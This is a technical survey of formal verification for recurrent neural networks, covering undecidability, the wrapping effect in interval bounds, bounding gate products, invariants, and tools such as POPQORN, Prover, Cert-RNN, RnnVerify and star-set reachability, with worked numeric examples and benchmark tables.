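Codes for tapes that begin with 0 lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and those for tapes that begin with 1 lie between 0.75 and 1. The gap lets the network read the first symbol exactly, as ReLU(4x − 2) − ReLU(4x − 3), which is 1 here. To remove that symbol, the network computes 4x − 3 = 0.4375, the code for the remaining tape 0, 1. To put a symbol at the front, it adds the symbol's digit and divides by 4. One number holds the tape to the left of the head and another holds the rest, so the network moves the head by transferring a symbol from one number to the other. The network simulates each step of the machine in a fixed number of its own steps.

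Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every machine, whether it will ever halt. It follows that no verifier can decide, for every recurrent network, whether its state ever enters a given region. Such a verifier could solve the halting problem if it were given a network that simulates the machine and checked whether the network's state reaches the region that stands for "halted". Bollig similarly proves that, for networks that receive an input at every step, no algorithm can decide in general whether some input sequence, of any length, brings the output to a given threshold.

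A particular network may still have a proof even though the general problem is undecidable. The running average h_t = 0.9·h_{t−1} + 0.1·x_t stays between −1 and 1 forever if it starts there and its inputs stay there, because each new state is a weighted average of two numbers in that range. A sound verifier may certify many networks this way, but on some it must stop without an answer or run forever.

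### Finite precision

*Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) objects that the Turing machine simulation unrealistically assumes infinite precision and unlimited computing steps for a given input. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) adds that gradient-based training is unlikely to find such a construction.

The precision problem appears quickly because each removal of a symbol multiplies the stored number by 4, and any error with it. A double-precision number has 53 binary digits, and a rounding error of 2⁻⁵³ grows to one half after 26 removals in a row. The simulation therefore needs a network that strongly amplifies small differences. Bournez and colleagues believe the problem becomes easier for networks whose update never increases the distance between two states, but they have not proved it.

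Finite precision also makes the problem decidable in principle. According to *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025), a recurrent network with D state values of k bits each is equivalent to a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. An algorithm could start from the allowed initial states and follow every possible transition until it found no new states. Four 8-bit values give about 4.3 billion states, which is few enough to list. But 64 values give too many to list, with 2⁵¹² states (a 155-digit number) at 8 bits each and 2²⁰⁴⁸ (617 digits) at 32 bits.

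*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) reports that verifying networks without memory remains NP-complete when numbers are rounded to fixed-point or floating-point values. With fixed-point numbers, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder, if the claim being verified can refer to individual bits.

### Bounds that grow when errors do not

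Many verifiers save time by replacing the exact set of possible states with a simpler set that contains it. The simplest is a box, which gives a minimum and a maximum for each component of the state. A box can be exact, as in an example from *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The update is h_t = ReLU(h_{t−1} + x_t), the state starts at 0, the first input lies between 0 and 2, and the second lies between 1 and 3. The bounds on the state are 0 to 2 after one step and 1 to 5 after two, and the network can reach all four limits.

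Boxes can become far too large even when the state has only two components. Suppose that each step rotates the state by 45 degrees and that the possible starting states form an upright square 0.1 wide. The true set remains a square of this size and only turns. But the smallest upright box around a square tilted by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide as the square. A verifier that stores only the box has to rotate that box at the next step and enclose it in a new one, so the width grows by a factor of √2 at every step. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026), which takes the example from the mathematician Ramon Moore, gives a width of 1.6 after eight steps, when the true square is back where it started. After 20 steps the box is 102.4 wide, which is 1,024 times its original width.

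This growth is called the wrapping effect, and it can occur even when the system suppresses errors. Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, studied the filter

x_n = 1.8·x_{n−1} − 0.9·x_{n−2} + 0.047·(u_n + u_{n−1} + u_{n−2})

with every input u between 9.95 and 10.05. This is a linear recurrent network. Its output settles near 14.1, and even the worst choice of inputs can then vary it only over a range about 0.55 wide. The intervals that Revol computed were 117 wide after 10 steps, about 320,000 after 20 and about 10³³ after 100.

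The minus sign explains the difference. In the filter itself, the two terms partly cancel. Interval arithmetic ignores the link between x_{n−1} and x_{n−2} and adds their uncertainties, so the widths follow

w_n = 1.8·w_{n−1} + 0.9·w_{n−2} + a constant

and grow by a factor of about 2.2 per step. An error in the filter's state shrinks by about 5% per step on average. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence that a network is sensitive, whereas a genuine counterexample settles the matter.

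Bounds also loosen from layer to layer in a deep feedforward network, but if that network handles each frame separately, the verifier starts from fresh bounds at the next frame. In a recurrent network, the loose bounds on h_t become part of the input to step t + 1.

Lohner's method limits wrapping by storing a box that turns with the set, but this takes more computation. In the experiments in *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, a program that used this method needed 85 small boxes to cover the rotating square at every stage of a full turn, while a version without it needed more and more boxes. According to Revol, Lohner's method takes about d³ operations per step for a state with d components, compared with d² for simpler methods. For 64 components, that is roughly 64 times as many operations.

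The verifier can also combine steps before drawing a box. Two turns of 45 degrees make one turn of 90 degrees, which takes an upright square to another upright square. A box drawn on every second step therefore never grows. In most recurrent networks, an activation function comes between the two turns and prevents the verifier from just multiplying the matrices.

Nonlinear functions can also bend the set. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* describes a line segment that bends into a parabola, which no single convex shape can fit closely. Its program covered the curve with 213 boxes at a tolerance of 0.3 and needed 46,421 at a tolerance of 0.02. Splitting produces far more boxes in higher dimensions. Even halving the range of every component of a 64-dimensional state once produces about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ boxes.

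Stacking recurrent layers loosens the bounds further. Zhang and Xu point out that each hidden state depends on both the layer below at the same step and its own layer at the previous step. Both states depend on the same earlier inputs, so bounding them separately allows combinations that never occur. Zhang and Xu therefore record the two states as a pair.

### Products inside gates

LSTMs and GRUs multiply gate values by other quantities that also vary with the input. Fixing which units are on or off in a ReLU network leaves a linear problem, but no similar on/off pattern makes these products linear.

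Suppose that a GRU computes

h_t = (1 − z_t)·h_{t−1} + z_t·g_t

where the gate z_t can take any value between 0 and 1, and both the old state and the candidate g_t lie between 0.9 and 1. The new state is a weighted average, so it also lies between 0.9 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the two products separately, finds that each lies between 0 and 1, and concludes that the new state lies between 0 and 2. If the candidate stays in its range, the upper bound rises by 1 at every step and reaches 21 after 20 steps. Relaxations designed for gate products give tighter bounds, though they are still approximate.

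Sigmoid and tanh cause a separate difficulty that also affects feedforward networks. Bollig shows that deciding every statement in a general specification language for networks with such functions is equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem, whose decidability is unknown. A small tolerance avoids this obstacle. Bournez and colleagues consider a verifier that must distinguish networks that can come within δ of the unsafe region from those that always stay more than 2δ away, and may give either answer in between. This problem is NP-complete for tanh and sigmoid networks with at most six units per layer and a horizon written out in full. Their result does not cover gate products.

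Attention also multiplies stored items by weights that depend on the input, so a manufacturer that replaces a GRU with a transformer still has to bound these products.

### The unknown starting state

A proof about a recurrent network must specify which hidden states a run may start from. Jacoby and colleagues start from zero, and so do Zhang and Xu, who say their method extends easily to other starting values. A zero state is correct for a network that has just started. After ten minutes of driving, the state could be almost any that such a drive can produce. At 20 frames a second, a 20-step certificate from zero therefore covers only the first second of a drive.

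To extend the proof to any other second, the engineer needs a set that contains every hidden state the network can reach. That requires an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Jacoby and colleagues note that finding invariants strong enough to prove a safety claim is typically undecidable.

For a plain tanh network, the box from −1 to 1 in every component is always an invariant, but it may be too large to be useful. For example, the latch h_t = tanh(2·h_{t−1}) keeps a positive state positive forever. Knowing only that the state lies between −1 and 1 isn't enough to prove that it will stay positive, because the box also contains negative starting states.

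*Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* points out that an LSTM's cell state has no fixed range. If an engineer can prove that the forget gate never exceeds 0.99, a cell that starts at zero stays between −100 and 100, but it may never reach most of that range on the road.

A feedforward network with a fixed window doesn't have this problem in open-loop use, because a proof that covers every allowed window of k frames holds at any point in the drive. The same is true of an LSTM whose hidden state is reset to zero for each new window.

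### Feedback without memory

A controller without memory must also be analyzed over long horizons once it drives a vehicle in a closed loop. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved that it is undecidable whether such a system ever reaches a given set of states, even when the controller is a feedforward ReLU network.

Their proof uses a two-counter machine, a simple program that keeps a line number and two whole numbers. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it, or jumps to another line if the counter is zero. These machines can compute anything a Turing machine can. The controller takes the three numbers as input and outputs their next values, which the system under control, known as the plant, takes as its new state. No algorithm can decide, for every such controller, whether the program ever reaches its final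 line. Schilling and Zimmermann call the controlled system "essentially recurrent" because the plant provides the memory that the network lacks.

This plant's counters must stay exact however large they grow, so it is not much like a car. Schilling and Zimmermann also studied a class of plants that can represent adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. The problem is semi-decidable for this class, meaning that a search will eventually find a violation if one exists but may never end if the system is safe.

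The effects of feedback and recurrence are easiest to separate by comparing four arrangements, all with ReLU networks and exact arithmetic:

| Arrangement | Exact proof over t steps | Proof with no time limit | Starting states to specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, open loop | One copy of the network, if the claim concerns each frame separately | Same proof as for one frame | None |
| Feedforward, closed loop | t copies of the network and the vehicle model | Undecidable in general | Vehicle states |
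| Recurrent, open loop | t copies of the network | Undecidable in general | Hidden states |
| Recurrent, closed loop | t copies of the network and the vehicle model | Undecidable in general | Vehicle and hidden states together |

In the open loop, recurrence alone causes the growth with time, the undecidability and the need for a set of starting states. In the closed loop, a feedforward controller already has all three problems, so none of them is specific to recurrence.

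Recurrence gives the closed loop a larger state. Suppose a vehicle model has four variables: the car's distance from the lane centre, its heading, its speed and its steering angle. Splitting the range of each in half gives 16 regions to check. Adding 64 hidden units raises that to 2⁶⁸ regions, or about 3 × 10²⁰. An engineer can set sensible limits on speed and lane position from the vehicle's design and the road, but a hidden unit has no physical unit of measurement and often no known meaning.

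The hidden state and the vehicle's state also depend on each other. A hidden state that records a sharp left bend normally occurs only when the car is in or near one. If a proof also has to cover that hidden state on a straight road, it may fail because of a combination that can never occur in driving. To exclude that combination, the engineer has to prove that the vehicle and the network can't reach it.

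## Computed bounds for sequences of fixed length

When the number of time steps is known, a verifier can often prove a limit on the output without trying every on/off pattern. Linear bound propagation encloses each activation function between two straight lines, which yields upper and lower bounds on the output as linear functions of the inputs. The worst case of a linear function is easy to calculate. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) extended this method to recurrent networks. The method is sound because the lines enclose every value the activation function can take, but they also enclose values that never occur, which makes it incomplete.

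### Linear bounds on a two-step network

Consider a ReLU network with two hidden units, p and q, which both start at 0 and receive one number x_t at each step:

p_t = ReLU(p_{t−1} − q_{t−1} + x_t + 2)

q_t = ReLU(x_t)

The output after two steps is y = p_2, which could be a steering angle in degrees. Suppose both recorded inputs are 0, so y = 4, and each input can be wrong by up to ε = 1. An engineer wants to prove that the angle stays below 5.2.

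The verifier first finds a range for the sum inside each activation. At step 1, the sum for p lies between 1 and 3. This unit is always on, so p_1 = x_1 + 2 exactly. The sum for q is x_1 itself, which lies between −1 and 1, so this unit may be on or off. For a sum s with a range from l to u that crosses zero, a common choice of lines is

u/(u − l) · s ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u/(u − l) · (s − l)

Here this gives x_1/2 ≤ q_1 ≤ (x_1 + 1)/2.

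At step 2, interval arithmetic puts the sum for p between 1 and 6. This unit is on too, and y = p_1 − q_1 + x_2 + 2. The verifier now substitutes backwards. Because q_1 has a minus sign, an upper bound on y needs the lower line for q_1:

y ≤ (x_1 + 2) − x_1/2 + x_2 + 2 = x_1/2 + x_2 + 4

The lower bound uses the upper line and comes to x_1/2 + x_2 + 3.5. Over the allowed inputs, y therefore lies between 2 and 5.5.

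Interval arithmetic alone gives a range of 1 to 6, while the true range is 2 to 5. Substitution gives a tighter range than interval arithmetic because p_1 and q_1 both depend on x_1, and half of that dependence cancels. Its upper bound of 5.5 is still above the 5.2 that the engineer needs, so the proof fails even though the claim is true.

In a larger network, the verifier starts from the output weights and works back one time step at a time. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line for each unit with a positive coefficient and the lower line for each unit with a negative one. It can run similar backward passes from intermediate steps to tighten the ranges of the sums there. Each pass runs back to the first frame, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

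At the end, the bound has the form

y ≤ a_1·x_1 + … + a_T·x_T + c

where a_t holds one coefficient for each pixel or sensor value in frame t. An error of size at most ε in that frame can raise the bound by at most ε times the dual norm of a_t, which depends on how the limit measures errors. Suppose that a frame has two pixels with coefficients 3 and −4, and that ε = 0.1:

- If each pixel can change by 0.1, an attacker raises the first and lowers the second, which adds 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
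- If the Euclidean length of the error is at most 0.1, the worst error points along the coefficients and adds 0.1 × √(3² + 4²) = 0.5.
- If the absolute changes may total only 0.1, the attacker spends everything on the second pixel and adds 0.4.

Under a per-step limit, the verifier adds the contributions of all frames. In the small network, contributions of 0.5 and 1 raise the bound from 4 to 5.5. Under a Euclidean budget ρ for the whole sequence, the verifier would multiply ρ by the Euclidean length of the vector of all coefficients.

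For a classifier, the verifier computes lower and upper bounds on the score of each class. It certifies the answer if the lower bound for the chosen class exceeds the upper bound for every other class. The largest ε at which this succeeds is the certified radius. The verifier finds it by binary search, because the bounding lines depend on ε, so no formula gives the radius directly.

### Planes for gate products

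A gate product depends on two varying quantities, so its bounds are a plane above and a plane below instead of lines. In the GRU example from the previous section, interval arithmetic gave a range of 0 to 2 for (1 − z_t)·h_{t−1} + z_t·g_t, where h_{t−1} and g_t both lie between 0.9 and 1. The upper planes are z_t for z_t·g_t and 1 − z_t for (1 − z_t)·h_{t−1}, and they add up to 1 because z_t cancels. The lower planes, 0.9·z_t and 0.9·(1 − z_t), add up to 0.9, so the planes give the exact range of 0.9 to 1.

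POPQORN's planes are harder to find because they must be functions of the sum inside the gate's sigmoid, and the sigmoid is curved. POPQORN finds them by gradient descent, which makes it slow. Ko and colleagues needed about four hours on a server with 16 graphics processors to certify 1,000 samples on LSTMs with 4 frames, and a day on LSTMs with 14.

They tested networks that read an image of a handwritten digit in slices, one per time step, and allowed errors in every slice. They also ran an attack on the same networks. The smallest harmful perturbation must lie between the certified radius, below which no attack can succeed, and the size of a successful attack. The table gives averages for networks with 32 hidden units, where the radius is the largest change to any pixel:

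| Network | Steps | Certified radius | Successful attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RNN | 4 | 0.0190 | 0.256 | 13 |
| Plain RNN | 7 | 0.0131 | 0.242 | 19 |
| Plain RNN | 14 | 0.0083 | 0.289 | 35 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.0202 | 0.255 | 13 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.0165 | 0.264 | 16 |
| LSTM | 14 | 0.0099 | 0.315 | 32 |

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.0190 is about five of the usual 256 grey levels. As the sequence length increases from 4 to 14 steps, the certified radius falls by more than half, while the attacks need slightly larger perturbations. This suggests that the bounds loosen with length, rather than that networks for longer sequences are more sensitive. The evidence is not conclusive, because each length has its own trained network and the attack prioritized success over finding the smallest perturbation.

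Comparisons between frames are ambiguous in a similar way. In a second experiment, Ko and colleagues gave an LSTM the pen strokes of a digit and perturbed one point at a time. They found that early points tended to have smaller certified radii, and attributed this to early points having more influence on the digit's shape. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern with image slices but attributes it to the verifier, because the approximation error from the first frame passes through every later step. Both effects may be present, and the certified radius alone does not show how much each contributes.

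### Faster and tighter planes

Prover, the verifier that Ryou and colleagues built, finds its bounding planes by linear programming. To bound a gate product from below, it samples 100 points and finds the plane that stays below the function at every sample with the smallest total gap. This plane may still rise above the function between samples, which would make the proof unsound. Prover therefore lowers the plane by the largest amount by which it exceeds the function. It can calculate this amount exactly because the maximum must occur at a corner of the region or at a point where the relevant derivatives are zero.

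The plane that fits one product best is not always the best for the whole proof, so Prover also computes five candidate planes for each bound and takes a weighted average of them, which is itself a valid bound. It adjusts the weights by gradient descent to improve the final comparison between classes. In an example with a single LSTM cell, this raises the lower bound on the correct class's lead from −0.11 to 0.01, so the proof succeeds.

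Ryou and colleagues ran POPQORN and Prover on the same seven-step LSTM with 32 hidden units, perturbing one slice at a time. For the first slice, POPQORN took an average of 2,160 seconds per image, while Prover took 348 seconds with adjusted weights and 65 seconds with a single plane. Both versions of Prover certified larger radii than POPQORN across all slices. The test used only ten images, so the size of the gain in radius is uncertain, but the difference in speed is large.

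With errors of up to 0.01 allowed in every slice, Prover with adjusted weights certified 91% of the first 100 correctly classified images at four steps and 63% at seven. At four steps, increasing the number of hidden units from 32 to 128 raised the share to 95%. Sequence length was therefore a greater obstacle than width in these tests.

Prover also certified LSTMs that recognise spoken words. On a set of 35 words, it proved 46% of the tested recordings robust to perturbations at −100 decibels, where the peak amplitude of the perturbation is 1/100,000 that of the speech. Ryou and colleagues describe this as the first verification of a realistic speech classifier, but the permitted noise is extremely faint.

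In 2021, Du, Ji and colleagues, in *Cert-RNN*, used zonotopes. A zonotope writes each quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared error terms, each of which can be any number between −1 and 1. In the two-step network above, the inputs are x_1 = e_1 and x_2 = e_2. The hidden units after the first step are

p_1 = 2 + e_1

q_1 = 0.25 + 0.5·e_1 + 0.25·e_3

where e_3 covers the space between the two lines around ReLU. The output is then

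y = 3.75 + 0.5·e_1 + e_2 − 0.25·e_3

which again lies between 2 and 5.5. The shared term e_1 records that p_1 and q_1 depend on the same input, which a box cannot do. Unlike backward substitution, this calculation runs forward through time, and each approximation of a nonlinear function adds another error term.

Cert-RNN replaces POPQORN's search for planes with formulas. It has nine cases for a sigmoid multiplied by a tanh, depending on the signs and sizes of the inputs, and three for a sigmoid multiplied by a plain value. Du and colleagues compared it with POPQORN on the same digit classifiers, with errors in one frame at a time:

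| Network, 32 hidden units | POPQORN radius | Cert-RNN radius | POPQORN time | Cert-RNN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RNN, 2 steps | 0.0084 | 0.0157 | 0.13 min | 0.61 min |
| Plain RNN, 14 steps | 0.0190 | 0.0270 | 1.4 min | 13 min |
| LSTM, 2 steps | 0.0147 | 0.0176 | 150 min | 8.4 min |
| LSTM, 7 steps | 0.0054 | 0.0056 | 1,523 min | 91 min |

At a radius of 0.01, Cert-RNN certified about 75% of samples on the two-step RNN, and POPQORN certified about 25%. On the seven-step LSTM, the two methods certified almost equal radii, and Cert-RNN's main advantage was speed. POPQORN was faster on the plain RNNs, which Du and colleagues attribute to its parallel code.

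Robustness is harder to certify when every frame can contain errors. In this setting, Cert-RNN's radius for the 14-step RNN with 32 units fell from 0.0270 to 0.0127. Du and colleagues did not run POPQORN in this setting and wrote that the method could not handle it, but Ko and colleagues had perturbed every frame in their main POPQORN experiment.

No such matched comparison exists for Prover and Cert-RNN, so their percentages cannot show which tool is better. Prover's 63% at seven steps was computed with errors allowed in every slice, while most of Cert-RNN's results allow them in only one, and each group trained its own networks.

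On film reviews, Cert-RNN certified an average radius of 0.0207 for a plain RNN and 0.0080 for an LSTM. Du and colleagues suspect that approximation errors in the gate products explain the difference. The smaller certified radius therefore does not show that LSTMs are less robust than plain RNNs.

Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify. *Cert-RNN* adds the worst case that the bounds permit to the training loss, and *RNN-Guard* (2023) describes a similar loss computed from the output zonotope. For a network that detects malicious web addresses, Du and colleagues raised the certified radius from 0.0361 to 0.0730, while accuracy fell from 94% to 91%. Training with simple interval bounds already reached 0.0702, so the tighter bounds added little. Training may have increased the radius by making the network less sensitive or only by making its bounds tighter.

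### Splitting neurons whose range crosses zero

The failed proof for the two-step network needs only one more step. The lines around q_1 are loose because x_1 can be positive or negative, so the verifier can treat the two cases separately:

- If x_1 lies between −1 and 0, q_1 is 0 and y = x_1 + x_2 + 4, which lies between 2 and 5.
- If x_1 lies between 0 and 1, q_1 equals x_1 and y = x_2 + 4, which lies between 3 and 5.

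The angle stays below 5.2 in both cases, which proves the claim. This method is branch and bound applied to one neuron. Splitting every uncertain neuron would produce too many cases, so the verifier must choose a few that matter.

Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, select which hidden units to split using attribution, which estimates how much each unit at each step contributes to the chosen class's score. They calculate these estimates from gradients at randomly perturbed inputs. Among units whose range crosses zero, their method keeps the five with the largest contributions and splits them in time order, because splitting an early unit first can tighten the ranges at every later step. After each split, the verifier recomputes the later bounds separately in each branch, and it certifies the input only if every branch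 succeeds.

Splitting at zero makes the linear bounds on ReLU exact on both sides. For tanh and sigmoid, it only narrows the gap between the upper and lower lines, and zero may not be the best place to split. For LSTMs, Lin and Hong therefore split at the point that minimizes the total area between the lines, which takes more computation.

Their main tests used plain RNNs with 16 to 128 hidden units. The inputs were small colour photographs from the ten-class CIFAR-10 set, reshaped into sequences of 8 to 32 steps, and pen strokes of digits with 30 to 45 steps. For each of the 50 samples in a setting, they raised the limit on Euclidean error per step from 0.005 towards 0.1 in increments of 0.001 until POPQORN-style bounds, computed without splitting, first failed. They then tried refinement at that error limit, with at most 31 refinements per setting, and counted the sample as recovered if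 the proof succeeded.

The results for CIFAR-10 give the number recovered out of the samples on which the unrefined method had failed:

| Steps | ReLU, 16 units | Tanh, 16 units | ReLU, 64 units | Tanh, 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 of 43 | 35 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| 12 | 16 of 47 | 34 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| 24 | 16 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| 32 | 18 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

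Recovery mostly falls as sequences get longer. Lin and Hong explain that a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the error that builds up over more steps. With 64 units, an 8-step network has 512 combinations of unit and step and a 32-step network has 2,048, but the method considers five candidates in both. Recovery declines similarly on the pen strokes. At 45 steps with 64 units, refinement recovered 3 of 50 samples for ReLU and 6 of 50 for tanh.

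The LSTM tests were smaller, with 4 to 32 hidden units and at most seven steps. With two steps and 8 units, refinement recovered 38 of the 49 samples that had failed. With seven steps, it recovered 8 to 15 of 50, depending on the number of hidden units. Each extra step adds several gate functions that the verifier must approximate.

If the unrefined method succeeds at a radius of 0.020 and fails at 0.021, a proof at 0.021 using splitting counts as a recovery. Splitting has then extended the certified radius to the next value tested, but the extension may be less than 0.001. The recovery counts are therefore not certified rates at a fixed radius, and a setting with many recoveries could still have small certified radii.

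The study also does not show how much attribution itself helps, because it compares refinement only with no refinement. Splitting randomly chosen neurons might have recovered some of the same samples. Attribution measures how much a neuron contributes to the score, not how loose its bounds are. If a neuron contributes a lot but its range barely crosses zero, splitting it may hardly tighten the bounds.

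Refinement always took extra time in the tests, and more for tanh than for ReLU. Most of that time went to checking the branches rather than calculating the attributions. Even with refinement, the method is incomplete.

### General-purpose verifiers

A general verifier can analyse an unrolled recurrent network if it supports all the network's functions. Plain ReLU networks are the easiest case. Ryou and colleagues describe an earlier method by Akintunde and colleagues that translates recurrent ReLU networks into mixed-integer linear programs, which combine continuous and on/off variables. The method does not handle the sigmoid and tanh functions in LSTMs.

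Lin and Hong describe general solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou as more complete than bound propagation but less scalable, and they cite newer branching methods for general nonlinear functions. Their experiments include none of these tools, nor Prover or Cert-RNN. The results therefore show what splitting adds to a form of bound propagation from 2019, but not whether the combination outperforms later verifiers.

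### From test sequences to driving

This kind of certificate covers every pattern of errors within ε of one recording, including a steady offset, but only for a fixed number of steps from a known hidden state.

A new drive will differ from every recording by far more than ε, so Prover's 63% applies only to the test images. To get a guarantee for each new sequence, the car would have to run the verifier while driving. Prover took about 32 seconds on a seven-step digit classifier with 32 hidden units, whereas a camera at 20 frames a second delivers a new frame every 0.05 seconds.

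A certificate also depends on the property the engineer chooses to check. Lin and Hong certify that the network's highest-scoring class stays the same, and they include samples that the network classifies wrongly. For those samples, a certificate proves that the wrong classification will not change. For steering, an engineer can set limits on the angle, as in the two-step example, but must then decide which angles are safe on that stretch of road.

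The tested networks are much smaller than a camera-based driving system. An eight-step CIFAR-10 sequence has 384 input values per step, while one full-HD colour frame has about 6.2 million, or 16,200 times as many. The longest sequences in Lin and Hong's study have 45 steps, which would last 2.25 seconds at 20 frames a second. Ryou and colleagues verified a larger LSTM, with four layers of 256 units and close to two million weights, but it classified a few seconds of motion-sensor readings into six types of human activity.

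If an image network first reduces each frame to a shorter list of features, an engineer could certify the recurrent part alone, with ε as the limit on errors in those features. For a guarantee about camera images, the engineer would also need to bound how much pixel errors can change the features.

In the speech experiments, this first stage is a fixed calculation that extracts the strength of different frequencies from the recordings before they reach the LSTM. When Ryou and colleagues replaced their linear bounds on this calculation with plain intervals, the certified share fell from 86% to 61% at −90 decibels and from 70% to 20% at −80 decibels. The LSTM was the same in both cases, so the looser bounds on the first stage caused the entire drop.

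## Computed proofs for long runs and feedback loops

With an invariant, a verifier only has to check that one step preserves a condition, so a longer run adds little work. Jacoby and colleagues used this idea to build RnnVerify, a tool for plain recurrent networks with ReLU units.

### An invariant for one neuron

Their example has one hidden unit, which adds each input to its stored value:

h_t = ReLU(h_{t−1} + x_t), with h_0 = 0

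The output is h_t itself. Every input lies between −3 and 3, and the claim is that the output stays below 16 for five steps. Unrolling would produce five copies of the unit. Jacoby and colleagues keep one copy and treat the stored value m = h_{t−1} as an ordinary input, with the step number t as another. This turns the recurrent network into a feedforward one of almost the same size. Since m could now be any number, the verifier needs a limit on it:

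m ≤ 3(t − 1)

The proof has three parts:

- At step 1, the stored value and the limit are both 0.
- If m is at most 3(t − 1) at step t, the new value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is the limit for step t + 1.
- At step 5, m is at most 12, so the output is at most 15.

An ordinary verifier for feedforward networks can check the second and third parts by searching for a violation. The network it searches stays the same size whether the horizon is five steps or 500.

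RnnVerify has to find the limit first. For a single unit, Jacoby and colleagues describe a search that repeatedly halves the range of possible slopes α in limits of the form α(t − 1). If the range is −8 to 8, the search first tries α = 0, which fails because an input of 3 breaks the limit in one step. Next it tries α = 4. Every step preserves this limit, but it allows an output of 4 × 4 + 3 = 19 at step 5, which is too weak to prove the claim. The search then lowers the slope to α = 2, which fails the one-step check, and finally tries α = 3, which passes both checks. Any slope of at least 3 and less than 3.25 would work.

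With several units in a layer, changing one limit can invalidate another. In an example adapted from Jacoby and colleagues, two units have stored values m and n, and each receives the same input between −3 and 3:

new m = ReLU(m + n − x)

new n = ReLU(−m + n + x)

Suppose the first guess is m ≤ 8(t − 1) and n ≤ 0. The limit on m passes the one-step check, but the limit on n fails because n can become positive. Raising the limit on n to 3(t − 1) fixes this, but at step 3 the new m can then reach 16 + 6 + 3 = 25. That exceeds its limit of 24, so the slope for m has to rise to 9. RnnVerify uses a mixed-integer program to find all the slopes in a layer together, and searches for slightly tighter ones if the final claim fails. The mixed-integer program contains conditions for every time step, but Jacoby and colleagues found that solving it was never the bottleneck.

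A limit that grows linearly with time fits the one-neuron example, whose output can rise by 3 at every step, but it fits much less well for a network in which the influence of old inputs fades. For the running average h_t = 0.9·h_{t−1} + 0.1·x_t with inputs between −1 and 1, the tightest limit of the form α(t − 1) is 0.1(t − 1). This allows a stored value of 1.9 at step 20 and 19.9 at step 200. The constant limit m ≤ 1 holds at every step, but it doesn't have the form α(t − 1).

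### Tests of RnnVerify

Jacoby and colleagues tested RnnVerify on networks trained to recognise 20 speakers. On a small network with one hidden layer, RnnVerify finished a 180-step query in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify, which is based on unrolling, timed out after 24 hours.

The main test used six networks of about 220 neurons each. Most were in feedforward layers, and each recurrent layer had only 2, 4 or 8 memory units. The inputs were 25 random lists of 40 numbers. Each list stayed constant over time, but each number could be off by up to 0.01, and this error could change from step to step. With horizons from 2 to 20 steps, this gave 2,850 queries. RnnVerify reported a proof for 1,919 of them (67%) and was inconclusive on the rest. The median time was 5.4 seconds and the longest was 95 minutes.

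The share of cases proved falls steeply as memory size grows, which the overall percentage does not show. On the network with a single layer of 8 memory units, RnnVerify proved all 25 cases at two steps, five at three steps and two at every longer horizon. Jacoby and colleagues attribute the general decline over time to the straight-line limits, which keep loosening while the true values typically grow little.

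Even a successful proof does not establish full robustness. Each query tested only whether the class with the second-highest score could overtake the top one, so another class might still do so. The inputs were also held constant, whereas in driving the camera image changes from frame to frame.

### Star sets

A reachable set contains every state that the network can be in at a given step. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) represents these sets as star sets, which record how units vary together, whereas RnnVerify bounds each unit separately. A star set contains every point reached by adding multiples of fixed vectors to a centre, where the multipliers must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Because the inequalities can cut off part of the set, a star set can represent any bounded convex shape (one without dents or holes)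 with flat sides, including a box or a zonotope.

In the one-neuron example, the first input is 3e_1, with e_1 between −1 and 1. ReLU treats positive and negative sums differently, so the exact method cuts the set in two: the state is 3e_1 if e_1 is positive and 0 if it is negative. At the second step the method adds 3e_2 to both pieces, and each sum may again be positive or negative, which makes four pieces. After five steps there are 32 pieces, and the highest value in any of them is 15.

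In the worst case, the number of pieces doubles for every hidden unit at every step, so eight units over 20 steps could produce 2¹⁶⁰ pieces, about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. The actual number is usually far smaller because many units stay on or off for every allowed input. On the small speaker network, 10 of the 25 test inputs still had a single piece at 20 steps. For the hardest input, the count rose from 3 at five steps to 34 at 10 steps, 377 at 15 and 4,181 at 20. The 20-step calculation for that input took 378 seconds. If this growth of about 62% per step continued, there would be about 63 million pieces at 40 steps. On average, the exact method was still about ten times as fast as RNSVerify at 20 steps.

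The exact method also produces every counterexample. The multipliers come from the inputs, so a piece that reaches a wrong answer identifies all the input sequences that lead there.

To avoid splitting, Tran and colleagues can enclose both branches of an uncertain ReLU in a triangle, which keeps the whole set in one star but makes it too large. They get tighter triangles by solving a linear program for each unit's range, or faster ones by estimating the ranges. The table compares both versions with RnnVerify on the six larger networks at 20 steps. It gives the number of inputs that each method reported as robust, out of 25, and the average time:

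| Memory units | RnnVerify | Star set, tighter | Star set, faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 (5.0 s) | 23 (0.08 s) | 23 (0.05 s) |
| 2 + 2 | 25 (8.3 s) | 9 (92 s) | 6 (0.28 s) |
| 4 | 12 (151 s) | 25 (0.13 s) | 24 (0.05 s) |
| 4 + 2 | 15 (14 s) | 18 (14 s) | 15 (0.33 s) |
| 4 + 4 | 8 (2.6 s) | 21 (509 s) | 12 (0.43 s) |
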